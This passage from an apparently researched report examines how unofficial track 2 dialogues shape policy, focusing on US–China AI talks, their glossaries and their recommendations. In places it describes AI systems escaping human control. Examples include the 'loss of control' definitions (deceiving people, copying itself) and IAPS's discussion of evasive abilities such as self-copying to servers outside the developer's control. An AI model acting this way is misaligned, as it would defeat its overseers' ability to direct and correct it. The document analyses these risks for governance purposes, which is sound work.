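Kaye treats the forum's origin as an example of "filtering", in which local experts adapt a foreign idea until their own governments can accept it. Canada and Australia had proposed a conference modelled on Europe's Cold War security conference. Governments in the region found this too Western and preferred a looser body of their own. The forum still introduced Western concepts such as confidence-building measures, arms control and verification into regional discussions. Kaye did not investigate the case herself, and relies on Amitav Acharya for the idea of filtering and on Jürgen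 Rüland for the suggestion that track 2 work supported the forum's creation.

The memorandum fits that suggestion, since it came before the leaders' decision and proposed something similar. This is better evidence than Evangelista had for Moscow. But the governments also had their own motives, because the Cold War had just ended and they were unsure how long American forces would stay and what a stronger China would do. The institutes may have given ministers a convenient form for a decision they were already close to making.

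Close ties to governments also had a drawback. Kaye reports Rüland's observation that participants in Asia-Pacific dialogues were often too connected to officials to introduce anything new. An institute that always knows what its foreign ministry will accept can get its papers read, but perhaps because they contain little that is new to the ministry.

South Asia has no such established route. Participants there brief officials through personal contacts or write articles. Some ideas have still reached governments. RAND, the American research institute that published Kaye's later book *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), lists several measures that India and Pakistan first discussed in track 2 meetings and then adopted officially, including advance notice of ballistic missile tests and military exercises. Filtering occurred here too. In one case, Indian policymakers who had attended workshops turned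 foreigners' proposals into an Indian initiative for an organisation to monitor such measures.

### When ideas get through

Access matters in all of these cases, and it is surest when a participant later takes office. I.K. Gujral of India and S.A.M.S. Kibria of Bangladesh both took part in an unofficial dialogue between their countries. Gujral then became foreign minister and later prime minister, and Kibria became finance minister. According to an account by Navnita Chadha Behera, which Kaye cites, their move into government did much to settle the two countries' dispute over the Farakka Barrage, a dam on the Ganges, but such direct influence is rare in South Asia. Organisers cannot know who will be in government in ten years, so RAND advises them to invite a wide range of people, including some who are hostile to the dialogue at first.

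Participants with access to government are often less open to new ideas, a problem Kelman had already identified. Kaye found that serving officials who attend "unofficially" often repeat their government's position because they fear criticism at home. Independent participants listen better but tend to have little influence, and many already believed in dialogue before they came. There is no obvious solution. An organiser can mix the two groups or choose recently retired officials, though retired officials gradually lose their contacts.

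An idea's influence also depends on timing. Rani concludes that if the Pugwash scientists had influence, it was because Soviet leaders already had other reasons to want an agreement. Political tension hinders unofficial dialogue, and RAND notes that unofficial channels are hardest to create when governments may need them most.

Technical knowledge helps when officials lack it, as Haas's theory predicts. Kaye quotes an analyst who thought unofficial experts significantly influenced India's nuclear thinking because few Indian officials understood nuclear weapons in operational terms. Çuhadar's findings on water suggest that expertise cannot replace political will. Expertise probably matters most where leaders have not yet decided what they want. Once they have a settled interest in an aquifer or a border, they can use technical advice to defend that interest.

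Finally, somebody inside government has to want the idea. Kaye calls this person a "mentor", an official who adopts a proposal and has the power to turn it into policy, provided that it is politically useful at home. Many officials are not looking for proposals. In his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, George Shultz, US Secretary of State for most of the 1980s, admits he was "somewhat leery" of track 2 diplomacy in office and recalls worrying that it would confuse other countries about American policy. More than once he had his department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with an initiative. The freedom to disown a dialogue therefore lets a government shut it out as well as test ideas through it. Jones blames both sides for such misunderstandings, because diplomats often do not understand what track 2 can and cannot do, and many track 2 practitioners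 do not know the pressures diplomats work under.

### Why influence is hard to measure

Most of what is known about how ideas from track 2 dialogues reach governments comes from people who took part. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1987) took pride in having helped "in some degree" to prevent nuclear war, and gave its work on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and several other agreements as examples. Von Hippel, who wrote about the 1964 talks, was active in unofficial arms control. In *Tracking for peace*, de Vries and Maoz note that researchers have rarely examined the effectiveness of Israeli–Palestinian track 2 meetings, and their own study draws on the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants. Participants' accounts are indispensable for learning what happened in private meetings. They are much less reliable about what happened afterwards within governments, because participants were not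 present for those discussions and have reasons to think their time was well spent.

Later accounts can also state such claims more firmly than earlier ones did. In 2001 a Jordanian who had written a joint study with an Israeli told Kaye in an interview that the study had affected the thinking of senior Jordanian officials and eventually the security section of the Israel–Jordan peace treaty. Kaye's 2005 paper presents this as the participant's view. RAND's summary of her 2007 book says simply that track 2 concepts "influenced sections" of the treaty. The participant may well have been right, but a reader of the summary would not know that the claim had depended on a participant's account.

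Confidentiality makes it difficult to check independently how track 2 dialogues influence governments. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) says that much of what happens in these discussions is confidential by design, and that they often exert influence by showing that a new approach is possible. Officials may never record having seen such a demonstration. Paffenholz and her colleagues met similar difficulties in their interview study (Paffenholz 2023) of the wars in Yemen and Syria, which includes an appendix on the problems of tracking the transfer of ideas.

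Statistics are of little help in judging whether track 2 dialogues work, because governments tend to permit them when relations are already improving. A researcher who compares countries with and without such meetings may then conclude that the meetings improved relations, when better relations led to the meetings. Rani cites one statistical analysis that found a positive effect, but gives it little weight. Case studies are biased in a different way, since scholars usually choose dialogues that seem to have succeeded. A reader writing a doctoral thesis on arms control agreements raised this objection to Rani's evaluation. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much a track 2 dialogue can achieve at its best, not what a typical one achieves. That is a fair defence of her method, but a funder cannot infer from her evaluation how often dialogues succeed.

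Kaye argues that much of the older literature overstates the impact of these dialogues and that hardened official diplomats understate it. She thinks most dialogues change how participants think but only rarely change policy. RAND estimates that about 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in Middle Eastern track 2 meetings during the 1990s. Those figures measure activity rather than impact, as do the numbers of rounds and papers that organisers like to report.

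Better evidence would begin with a dated document containing an idea that officials did not already hold. A researcher would then need to show that a particular official received the idea, that it later appeared in a government text, and that it did not come from another source. The ASEAN-ISIS memorandum meets the first requirement and perhaps some of the others. In the Soviet case, the scientists' change of mind is well documented, but the records from inside the government are missing. Crediting experts with the American–Chinese statement of 2024 on nuclear weapons would require the same kind of evidence, and both governments' internal records are still closed.

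## What has the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI produced since 2019?

By mid-2026 the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had held 14 rounds of dialogue and published parallel summaries of their work, parallel glossaries and a set of papers on military AI. Tracing an idea from experts to officials requires dated documents like these. The teams had also exchanged memos and played war games, but outsiders know of both only from participants' descriptions.

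### How the dialogue began and who takes part

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) was a public webinar in which members of both teams looked back on their work. Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings approached Fu Ying about a dialogue on AI and national security after a session on AI governance at a forum in July 2019. The first round took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue while working at Brookings, dated the idea to around 2018. There was much talk of an AI arms race at the time, and the US and Chinese governments had little trust in each other and hardly communicated about the subject. Meserole believed that norms on nuclear proliferation had begun between two powers and then spread, and he hoped that rules on AI could do the same.

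The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the meetings. Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire who founded Minderoo, also takes part. He gave closing remarks at the twelfth round, according to CISS's report (2025), and in the webinar he promoted his own slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens". He also told the audience that progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". But the teams had published two separate glossaries, so donors' accounts of what the dialogue has achieved need checking as much as participants' do.

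During the pandemic the teams met online. Since 2024 they have met in Munich three times and in Bali, Venice and Dubai once each. More than 40 people attended the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, according to CISS (2026). Colin Kahl, who was under secretary of defense for policy under Biden, has led the American team since about 2023. Its other members include Hass, Edelman and Michael Sellitto of Anthropic. Regular members of the Chinese team include Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and CISS's other deputy director, Chen Qi.

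Some members work for military institutions, although they attend unofficially. The Chinese glossary group listed in CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) includes two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese armed forces. CISS (2024) reports that Jackie Kerr of the National Defense University, a Pentagon institution, co-chaired the Bali session on terms in June 2024. The Chinese team list in CISS's *Interim Report* (2024) on the dialogue ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified", so outsiders cannot tell exactly how close the team is to its government.

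### Memos and war games

Meserole said that the teams agreed at the start to stay out of public view, and that a few years passed before they published anything about the dialogue. Before the early rounds, each side circulated memos explaining how it understood a topic. Meserole thought the most useful memos were about failure modes, the ways an AI system can go wrong. If a military thinks its rival is unaware of these failures, it expects the rival to rush unsafe systems into service, and so has a reason to cut corners itself. The memos showed each team that the other's experts understood the dangers.

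That is a plausible benefit, but the memos are private, so outsiders can't judge whether the reassurance reached the people who buy weapons. The summary reports that the institutes sent to government departments are also private, though they would be much better evidence of transfer than anything the teams have published.

The war games began as short hypothetical cases. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs such games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told the webinar that her early scenarios included the use of nuclear weapons. She wrote them so players could not tell whether China or the United States had caused an accident, which let them discuss it without defending their own country. Later the organisers put Americans and Chinese on the same teams. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider learned from their choices what each feared most.

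According to Xiao and Zhu, the teams used scenarios because there were few real cases of military AI to discuss. The scenarios covered lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous technologies in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that support decisions in battle. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese expert on cybersecurity, recalled that almost everyone repeatedly stressed the need to keep a human in the loop.

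In its interim report, CISS promised a publication on the scenarios and the principles for designing them. It may not have appeared yet. In their June 2026 report, Xiao and colleagues mention only project reports and terminology reports among the dialogue's publications.

### The summaries of April 2024

Each institute published a summary in April 2024, a few weeks before the official meeting in Geneva. Hass and Kahl wrote the American one for Brookings. They explained that the teams had worked discreetly partly to help the two governments gain confidence in dealing with each other directly. They also reported several agreements:

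- AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, particularly the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians and the ban on disproportionate harm to civilians.
- Such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control.
- Humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Chinese summary lists different points. According to CISS, the experts agreed that governments should watch for unpredictable AI systems, biased algorithms, and hackers or terrorists who misuse the technology. The summary also covers the work on terms and scenarios. The English text contains nothing about nuclear weapons or the law of war, although Biden and Xi endorsed human control of nuclear decisions seven months later.

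Outsiders can confirm from the summaries that the American team reported an agreement on nuclear weapons in April 2024, but because of the omission they have to rely on the Americans for the Chinese team's view at that time. The omission doesn't show that the Chinese experts disagreed, since CISS may have found the subject too sensitive to publicise.

### Why the teams wrote two glossaries

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams at first planned to write a joint glossary of AI terms. They set up a working group on terminology at their seventh round, and it first met by video on 10 August 2023, CISS reported. In September the experts discussed 25 entries that appeared on both sides' lists and agreed to publish a joint glossary, according to CISS (2023). They had a precedent in a joint glossary of nuclear terms. Xiao told the webinar that the five established nuclear powers, which include China and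 the United States, had published it in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

By February 2024 the plan had changed. Hass and Kahl wrote that the teams had compared the definitions their governments' agencies already used, rather than seeking "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". Brookings published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on 30 August 2024, and CISS published 26 entries of its own that year.

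According to the Brookings page, parallel glossaries help each team understand precisely what the other means. Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, said in the webinar that the group's purpose was "understanding why we define things differently". The teams probably also had a practical reason for keeping parallel glossaries, since both drew heavily on government documents, which unofficial experts have no power to change.

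The entries on autonomous weapons illustrate the problem. The American team quotes a Pentagon directive, under which a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. CISS quotes a 2022 Chinese government paper that divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five features: it is lethal, it works without human involvement throughout its mission, nobody can stop it after activation, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that humans did not predict.

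A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys an order to stop is autonomous by the American definition, but it lacks at least one of the features China requires to class an autonomous weapon as "unacceptable." If Chinese diplomats offered to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, American negotiators might wrongly expect the ban to cover that drone. A single definition vague enough for both governments to accept would have hidden this difference.

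Chinese participants have nevertheless described the 25 shared terms in ways that suggest more agreement than the glossaries contain. Xiao and Zhu wrote of a "consensus" on the terms, and CISS's interim report referred to their "joint interpretation". Since the published definitions differ, 25 seems to be the number of terms that both sides wanted to define.

The meetings and glossaries have since moved from weapons towards the risks of advanced AI. At the eleventh round, in Venice in October 2024, the experts discussed catastrophic risk and AI-generated disinformation, according to CISS (2024). CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that the teams exchanged 20 risk-related terms in Munich in February 2025 and that each team defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its page in March.

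Some of the new definitions are surprising. Brookings counts a risk as catastrophic if it would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. The American team cites a book about US defence planning in the 1960s for this threshold. A Chinese negotiator who knew the word "catastrophic" only from ordinary English might not realize that ten million American deaths in an AI-assisted epidemic would not be enough on their own to meet the definition, because they would be far below 20% of the population.

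In Dubai in November 2025, the teams discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's report on the thirteenth round (2025). Both teams published definitions of the term soon afterward. CISS has produced three reports on terminology, and Brookings has published one glossary and updated it twice.

### "Loss of control" in the two glossaries

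Li Qiang, a specialist in military law on the Chinese team, devoted CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) to this term. He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, so he built one from general definitions of control and a Chinese framework for AI safety. Under his definition, an AI system is out of control if it does not operate in line with people's intended objectives, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. He also includes cases in which poor safeguards let terrorists use a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles.

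Brookings published its definition about three weeks later, in January 2026. It covers situations in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", for example because the system deceives people or copies itself. It excludes malfunctions if people can still direct and oversee the system, and misuse by terrorists, because they are directing it.

| Event | Loss of control for Brookings? | Loss of control for CISS? |
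|---|---|---|
| A system copies itself to other computers and nobody can stop it | Yes | Yes |
| A system pursues the wrong objective, but its operators notice and switch it off | No | Yes |
| Terrorists get an obedient model to help them design a weapon | No | Yes |

Suppose the two governments promised to alert each other to any "loss of control", and terrorists then used an American company's model to help make a biological weapon. American officials might treat this as a crime outside the agreement and send no alert. Chinese officials who found out later could accuse Washington of hiding an incident.

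Washington could make the opposite mistake if Beijing sent an alert about a military supply system that had pursued the wrong objective until its operators switched it off. U.S. officials might think that a Chinese system had escaped human control and was still running. A negotiator who had read both glossaries could avoid these misunderstandings by listing the events that require an alert. The governments will need a similar list for the AI incident channel that they agreed to set up in September 2026, if its rules use this term.

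Li also considers legal responsibility. International law has two tests for whether a state controls an armed group, and Li suggests applying both to AI systems. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as supporting it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act. If an autonomous weapon carried out a strike by accident, a government might use the stricter test to argue that it had not controlled the weapon because nobody had specifically ordered the strike. The American entry does not cover responsibility, so the two teams may have more to compare on this question.

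Translation can cause misunderstandings too. The English version of Li's report warns that terrorists could acquire dangerous knowledge "without insufficient management". The Chinese text means the opposite, that this could happen without effective management.

### The papers on military AI

Melanie Sisson, a member of the American team, asks in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* how two governments could decide which dangers to deal with first. Replies by Kahl, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian appear with her paper.

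Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases: a cause, an action by an AI-enabled system, the effects of that action, and the harmed state's response. The cause may be a technical failure, such as an error in the AI model or a distorted signal, or a government's deliberate or accidental use of the system. Governments could rank these causes by risk, meaning probability multiplied by seriousness. They could also count the foreseeable scenarios in which each cause leads to a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sisson admits that all three methods are imperfect. There is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, some scenarios are unforeseeable, and predictions about technology need constant updating.

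Kahl's reply focuses on verification. An observer cannot easily tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI, and similar software may run in civilian and military networks. Inspections thorough enough to find out could expose military secrets. He therefore suggests steps that would need less intrusive checks, such as having the two countries notify each other of military exercises that involve AI-enabled systems. They could also exchange their principles for testing such systems without sharing code, and pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

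Sun would first regulate the technologies closest to deployment, while watching for others that might suddenly advance. He also warns that people who are supposed to control a weapon may in practice only give formal approval, with little chance to intervene. Like Kahl, he proposes advance notification, though he would apply it to deployments. He also proposes reports after operations. Members of both teams have therefore publicly proposed notification as a confidence-building measure, and officials could develop it further.

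Xiao doubts that technical measures can achieve much without more trust. She describes the competition over AI as a security dilemma, in which each country's attempts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Her examples are American export controls and investment restrictions. She wants both countries to define the areas in which national security rules out cooperation, and to stop expanding them. Kahl does not discuss export controls. The Americans and Chinese had disagreed about whether they belonged on the agenda in Geneva, and the experts' papers do not resolve the question.

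Sisson hopes that her model will help people from both countries prepare for cooperation "when the time is right". This fits the dialogue's next task as participants had described it in Bali, a month after the Geneva meeting, which was to provide "knowledge reserves and intellectual support" for the official talks.

### Remaining disagreements and uneven progress

The American and Chinese teams both want humans to control AI-enabled weapons, but they define "meaningful human control" differently. CISS's definition requires a person to confirm critical steps, including the target and the decision to strike. The American definition requires operators to make informed decisions and to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. It also requires proper testing of the weapon and training for its operators. If both countries promised to maintain meaningful human control, one could therefore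 accuse the other of breaking the promise when the other believed it was keeping it.

Xiao and Zhu acknowledge that the teams could not agree on the difference between autonomy and intelligence. The American glossary defines an unmanned system's intelligence by how autonomously it can operate. CISS defines an intelligent weapon by the AI, sensors and automation it contains, which give it some degree of autonomy. An agreement to limit "intelligent weapons" might therefore cover different equipment in each country.

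The teams also disagreed about artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human abilities across most tasks. Hass said in the January 2025 webinar that the Chinese experts were more sceptical about when it would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. Lu thought existing methods would not lead to it. Dong attributed the gap partly to different philosophical traditions and partly to investors, who put Chinese start-ups under more pressure to earn money quickly from practical products. Xiao added that scientists in China also disagreed among themselves. Despite the Chinese experts' doubts, the teams have since spent much of two rounds discussing the danger of losing control of advanced systems.

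Another difference was in what the two governments had published. Schneider said that Washington had already released policies on the military use of AI, while the American experts were still waiting for similar documents from China. Without those documents, a glossary based on official sources would be less detailed.

In July 2026 Hass said on the Brookings podcast that progress over the dialogue's seven years had been "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the talks would suddenly become more productive. The publications partly fit this description. About a year after the terminology group first met, both institutes had published summaries and Brookings had released its first glossary. In March 2025 each side published nine more definitions, but over the next ten months each published only one more.

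But publication dates are a poor measure of progress, because the teams chose to publish little in the early years and may have found the later terms harder to define. In January 2025, Xiao said that the dialogue had met its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited what else it could do. Outsiders can use the glossaries to check how well each team explained its terms, but they have only the participants' word that the dialogue built trust.

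## How do other AI dialogues choose their topics, participants and outputs?

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked out of public view for years and then published separate definitions. Among four other series where Americans and Chinese discuss AI, one group publishes joint recommendations, while another announces little more than the date of its meeting. The choices of output, participants and topics are connected, because a public text limits what people are willing to say, and who takes part limits which subjects the group can usefully discuss.

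### What outsiders get to read

The most detailed joint document comes from the dialogue on the digital economy that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations runs with the China-U.S. Green Fund, an investment fund. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, leads the American delegation, and the fund's chairman, Xu Lin, leads the Chinese one. The delegates talk off the record and then issue a "Consensus Agreement" with recommendations. The published version has no signatures, but it lists the members of both delegations beneath conclusions on which "both sides agreed".

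After the October 2025 round in Beijing, the delegates made these recommendations on AI:

- The two countries should agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- They should start talks on AI safety and security, concentrating on methods of testing models that are compatible across the two countries.
- Leading AI laboratories and safety experts should hold a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control, free from bilateral pressures.
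- At the United Nations and elsewhere, both governments should promote "red lines", limits that AI development must not cross, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks.
- Both countries should consider joint research on training data and on AI for health care, biotechnology and green technology.

The delegates called official engagement on the digital economy "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained", and said that track 2 meetings were often the only place for a substantive exchange. They may have had an interest in saying so, but their assessment fits the record of 17 months without dedicated AI talks. They wanted to link track 2 meetings formally to official talks in 2026, with track 2 leading to track 1.5 and then to track 1. They also asked for contact points that would survive a change of administration, and for official talks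 on less sensitive subjects such as AI in medicine.

A yearly text also lets outsiders follow how the delegates' views change. After the October 2024 round, according to the text from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the delegates asked the governments to continue the official AI talks and add subjects such as watermarks for AI-generated images. They also suggested that China consider setting up an AI safety institute and that Washington support its entry into the international network of such institutes. Loss of control and red lines were absent from their AI recommendations that year but appeared a year later. By then the official talks had lapsed, so the delegates asked for talks to begin.

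The dialogue led on the Chinese side by the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) publishes far less. Its second meeting took place by video on 7 August 2024. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024) describes the content only as "candid and in-depth discussions on AI". The notice of the third meeting, carried by Tencent News, gives a topic, "Current Risks in AI Governance and Proposed Recommendations", but lists no recommendations. It records only that both sides thought AI governance important and wanted to keep talking.

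The experts who met in Thailand in May 2024 wanted to produce a technical document. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that the American side intended to finalise proposed standards for testing military AI there. That December, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a summary of a white paper on the same subject, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). American, Chinese, Indian and European experts had worked on the white paper for nearly two years in a track 2 dialogue.

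The white paper probably came from the series that met in Thailand, although neither account mentions the other. The former official had wanted standards for investigating accidents, so that each country could trust the other to keep a faulty weapon out of service until it had fixed the cause. One of the 22 practices in the white paper is for governments to consider standards for investigating and remedying "high consequence incidents". The experts also recommend testing AI systems in conditions close to real operations and continuing to test them after deployment.

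Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) want as much publicity as they can get, and they sign public statements. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Participants had met five times by mid-2026. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists informing "intergovernmental processes" among its purposes.

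| Dialogue | Participants | Main subjects | What outsiders can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital economy dialogue | Former officials, academics, business people | Chips, AI, wireless networks | Joint recommendations and lists of delegates |
| CPIFA dialogue | Former officials, academics, company executives | AI governance | Short notices with some names |
| Series that met in Thailand | Former officials and officers, other experts | Autonomous weapons, testing of military AI | Probably the white paper on testing |
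| IDAIS | Computer scientists, later also governance experts | Catastrophic risks from advanced AI | Signed statements |

### The price of a public text

Samm Sacks values track 2 meetings partly because participants don't have to produce a public consensus. People are more careful when they have to agree on a joint text. An American who doubts that export controls work, or a Chinese professor who thinks a domestic safety rule is failing, might say so over dinner but would not want to sign a text that says it. Some subjects could hardly appear in a joint text at all. According to NPR, Washington tends to worry about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control, while Beijing tends to worry about self-reliance in hardware and the stability of its regime. Chinese experts may be able to discuss regime stability in private, but they are unlikely to publish a joint paragraph about it with Americans.

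The former official gave DefenseScoop an example of unpleasant candour from a session on acceptable error rates. A Chinese participant suggested that a 75% safety level would be enough. When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, he asked what the harm would be: "One dead American?" He may have been joking. A drafting committee would have cut the remark, but the Americans learned from it that they could not assume both sides had the same idea of "safe enough".

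The digital economy delegates make publishing easier by keeping the discussion off the record and attributing disputed views to one side. Their 2024 text describes Chinese complaints about American chip restrictions in one paragraph and American complaints about closed Chinese markets in the next. In 2025 they recorded that Chinese participants saw Beijing's controls on rare earths as a response to American export restrictions, without committing the Americans to that view. They also allow time for editing after the meeting. The 2025 text, for example, refers to an agreement on TikTok that came after the delegates met.

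*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers, suggests that they consider releasing a summary afterwards. American and Chinese developers might both neglect safety measures because each expects the other to do so. That expectation becomes harder to defend if experts from both countries say publicly that they are worried about the same risks. A dialogue that publishes nothing can reassure only the people who took part and those they brief.

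The guide recommends keeping secret who said what, and weighing whether to reveal who attended. One compromise is to announce only some of the names, and CPIFA's February 2025 notice comes close to this. It names eight Chinese delegates, but on the American side only the co-chairs, Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary. It describes the other Americans as "a rotating set of leaders" from government and business. Anonymity may spare them criticism at home, but it prevents outsiders from judging whose opinions the Chinese delegates were hearing.

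Whether organisers should publish a statement depends on what they want. If they mainly want officials to understand how the other side thinks, they lose little by not publishing one, provided that someone briefs the officials. The IDAIS scientists want to persuade governments in general, so a meeting without a statement would serve little purpose for them.

### How organisers pick topics

In the series that met in Thailand, each topic grew out of the previous one. Jack Shanahan joined around 2020, when the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. According to the former official, the Chinese participants preferred to begin with broad principles, and the Americans used scenarios to convince them that principles were not enough. In one scenario involving two invented countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", one country's weapon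 hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The algorithm is at fault, and nobody intended the attack.

The players quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation in a tense relationship. A country could make it credible only if it had already done a lot of work on safety standards and transparency. That gave both sides a reason to discuss how militaries test AI, their next topic. After Thailand they planned to turn to chemical and biological weapons, because they feared that terrorists could combine language models with AI tools for designing biological molecules. Only Americans have described this sequence in public, so their Chinese counterparts might remember the persuading differently.

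The IDAIS scientists have also built on earlier meetings. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines and called for domestic regulation and international cooperation to enforce them, according to the summary of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In Venice that September they dealt with enforcement, and in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) they asked states to prepare for emergencies, set up a framework for assuring safety and support research on independent verification. In Shanghai in July 2025 they concentrated on keeping advanced systems under human control, Gu (古, 2025) reported in *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*.

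By 2026 more immediate dangers had become prominent. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the statement from the London meeting warns that within a year people with very little technical skill will gain some cyberattack abilities that only states have had. The signatories expected biological misuse to follow soon after.

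Researchers can also look for common ground before anybody meets. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 AI policy documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. The researchers left out international declarations and think tank reports because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people.

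The researchers read every document line by line and marked passages about a particular risk or a particular way of governing AI. This produced 430 quotations, 241 from China and 189 from the United States. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each subject and discussed their differences until they reached the same judgment. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities.

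| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; systems are unreliable | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; deliberate attempts to make a system fail; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
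| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; legal liability; pilot schemes |

The strong overlaps are mostly on subjects where agreement is expected, such as making AI reliable. The moderate overlaps offer more to discuss. Both China and the United States, for example, had begun to worry that AI could help people make chemical weapons. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for answers about hazardous chemicals, but it treated such answers as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's executive order on AI focused instead on how much a model would add to what a would-be attacker could already find on the internet. A model that refused to answer a list of forbidden questions might pass the Chinese test and still give an expert useful help with making a weapon. American and Chinese evaluators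 could usefully explain to each other what their tests are meant to find.

Siddiqui and colleagues also suggest who should discuss what. They would give the two governments the subjects closest to national security, including tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies could handle the reliability of commercial products, and an existing industry coalition could bring Chinese companies into its work on labelling AI-generated content. For track 2, they recommend newer ideas on which each country has some experience, such as registering models, setting computing-power thresholds above which stricter rules apply, and using AI to evaluate other AI.

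The study gives organisers a starting point, but its results are dated. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American quotations come from the executive branch, many of them from a Biden order that is no longer in force. They found only some Chinese concern about systems that escape human control. Eighteen months later, the Chinese delegates to the digital economy dialogue endorsed a high-level dialogue on that subject. The researchers also point out that the areas where countries agree are not necessarily the most useful ones to discuss. Two countries may gain more from discussing a dangerous disagreement than from confirming that they both want reliable products.

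### Subjects that could give secrets away

Even a promising topic may be unsafe to discuss. In its May 2024 memo, IAPS warns organisers about two kinds of harm. The first is proliferation, where participants spread knowledge that helps others build AI with military or other dangerous uses. The second is unintended disclosure, where they reveal how capable their country's systems are, which their government wants to keep secret.

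Safety research can also make AI more useful to a rival's army. For example, the common method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes the model easier to control, but also more useful. IAPS therefore prefers research that does little to improve a model's abilities, such as detecting abnormal behaviour or preventing a system from seeking power that its task does not require. It also recommends work on how AI systems from different developers interact, since neither country can solve that problem alone.

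Disclosure is harder to guard against, because people can reveal a secret without stating it. If an American mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a particular dangerous ability, Chinese participants may infer that the models are close to having it. If one delegation talks only about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the other may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the first has seen something alarming in its own laboratories. Disclosure is not always harmful. Governments sometimes reveal their strength on purpose to reassure or deter a rival, and the theoretical models that IAPS reviews differ on when more information makes an AI race more dangerous.

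IAPS divides the abilities that evaluations test into offensive ones, such as knowing how to build a biological weapon, and evasive ones, such as copying oneself to a server that the developer does not control. Evaluators often have to work to draw out a model's full ability. Explaining how to do this for biological weapons could teach a rival how to get weapons advice from a model. A rival would gain less from knowing how to make a system escape human oversight, because such a system would be hard to use against a chosen target. IAPS therefore considers the technical details of evasion tests safer to share, though not free of risk.

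This advice has become harder to follow. The signatories in London thought the most urgent dangers were cyberattacks and biological misuse, and they called for better evaluations of both. IAPS would be most cautious about sharing technical methods related to offensive abilities like these. Experts can still discuss who should carry out the tests, how much access testers need and what published research shows. But they cannot safely compare their most revealing results, which would be the best evidence that the danger is real.

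The memo does not discuss espionage, which participants take for granted. The former official told DefenseScoop that somebody at every meeting was surely collecting information on the Americans. He did not mind, because the Americans had information they wanted to convey, and it would arrive faster through Chinese intelligence.

### Too many diplomats, too few engineers

In June 2024 Xu and Sun argued that track 2 dialogues on AI had too few technical and industry experts. They thought groups of mostly foreign policy and military people would focus on geopolitics and neglect the technical side of safety. Scientists could identify problems that diplomats would miss, and people from companies knew how developers build and use the systems. They also expected scientists to make the talks less political, because academics focus on technical questions rather than discussing existential risks "with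 an alarmist attitude".

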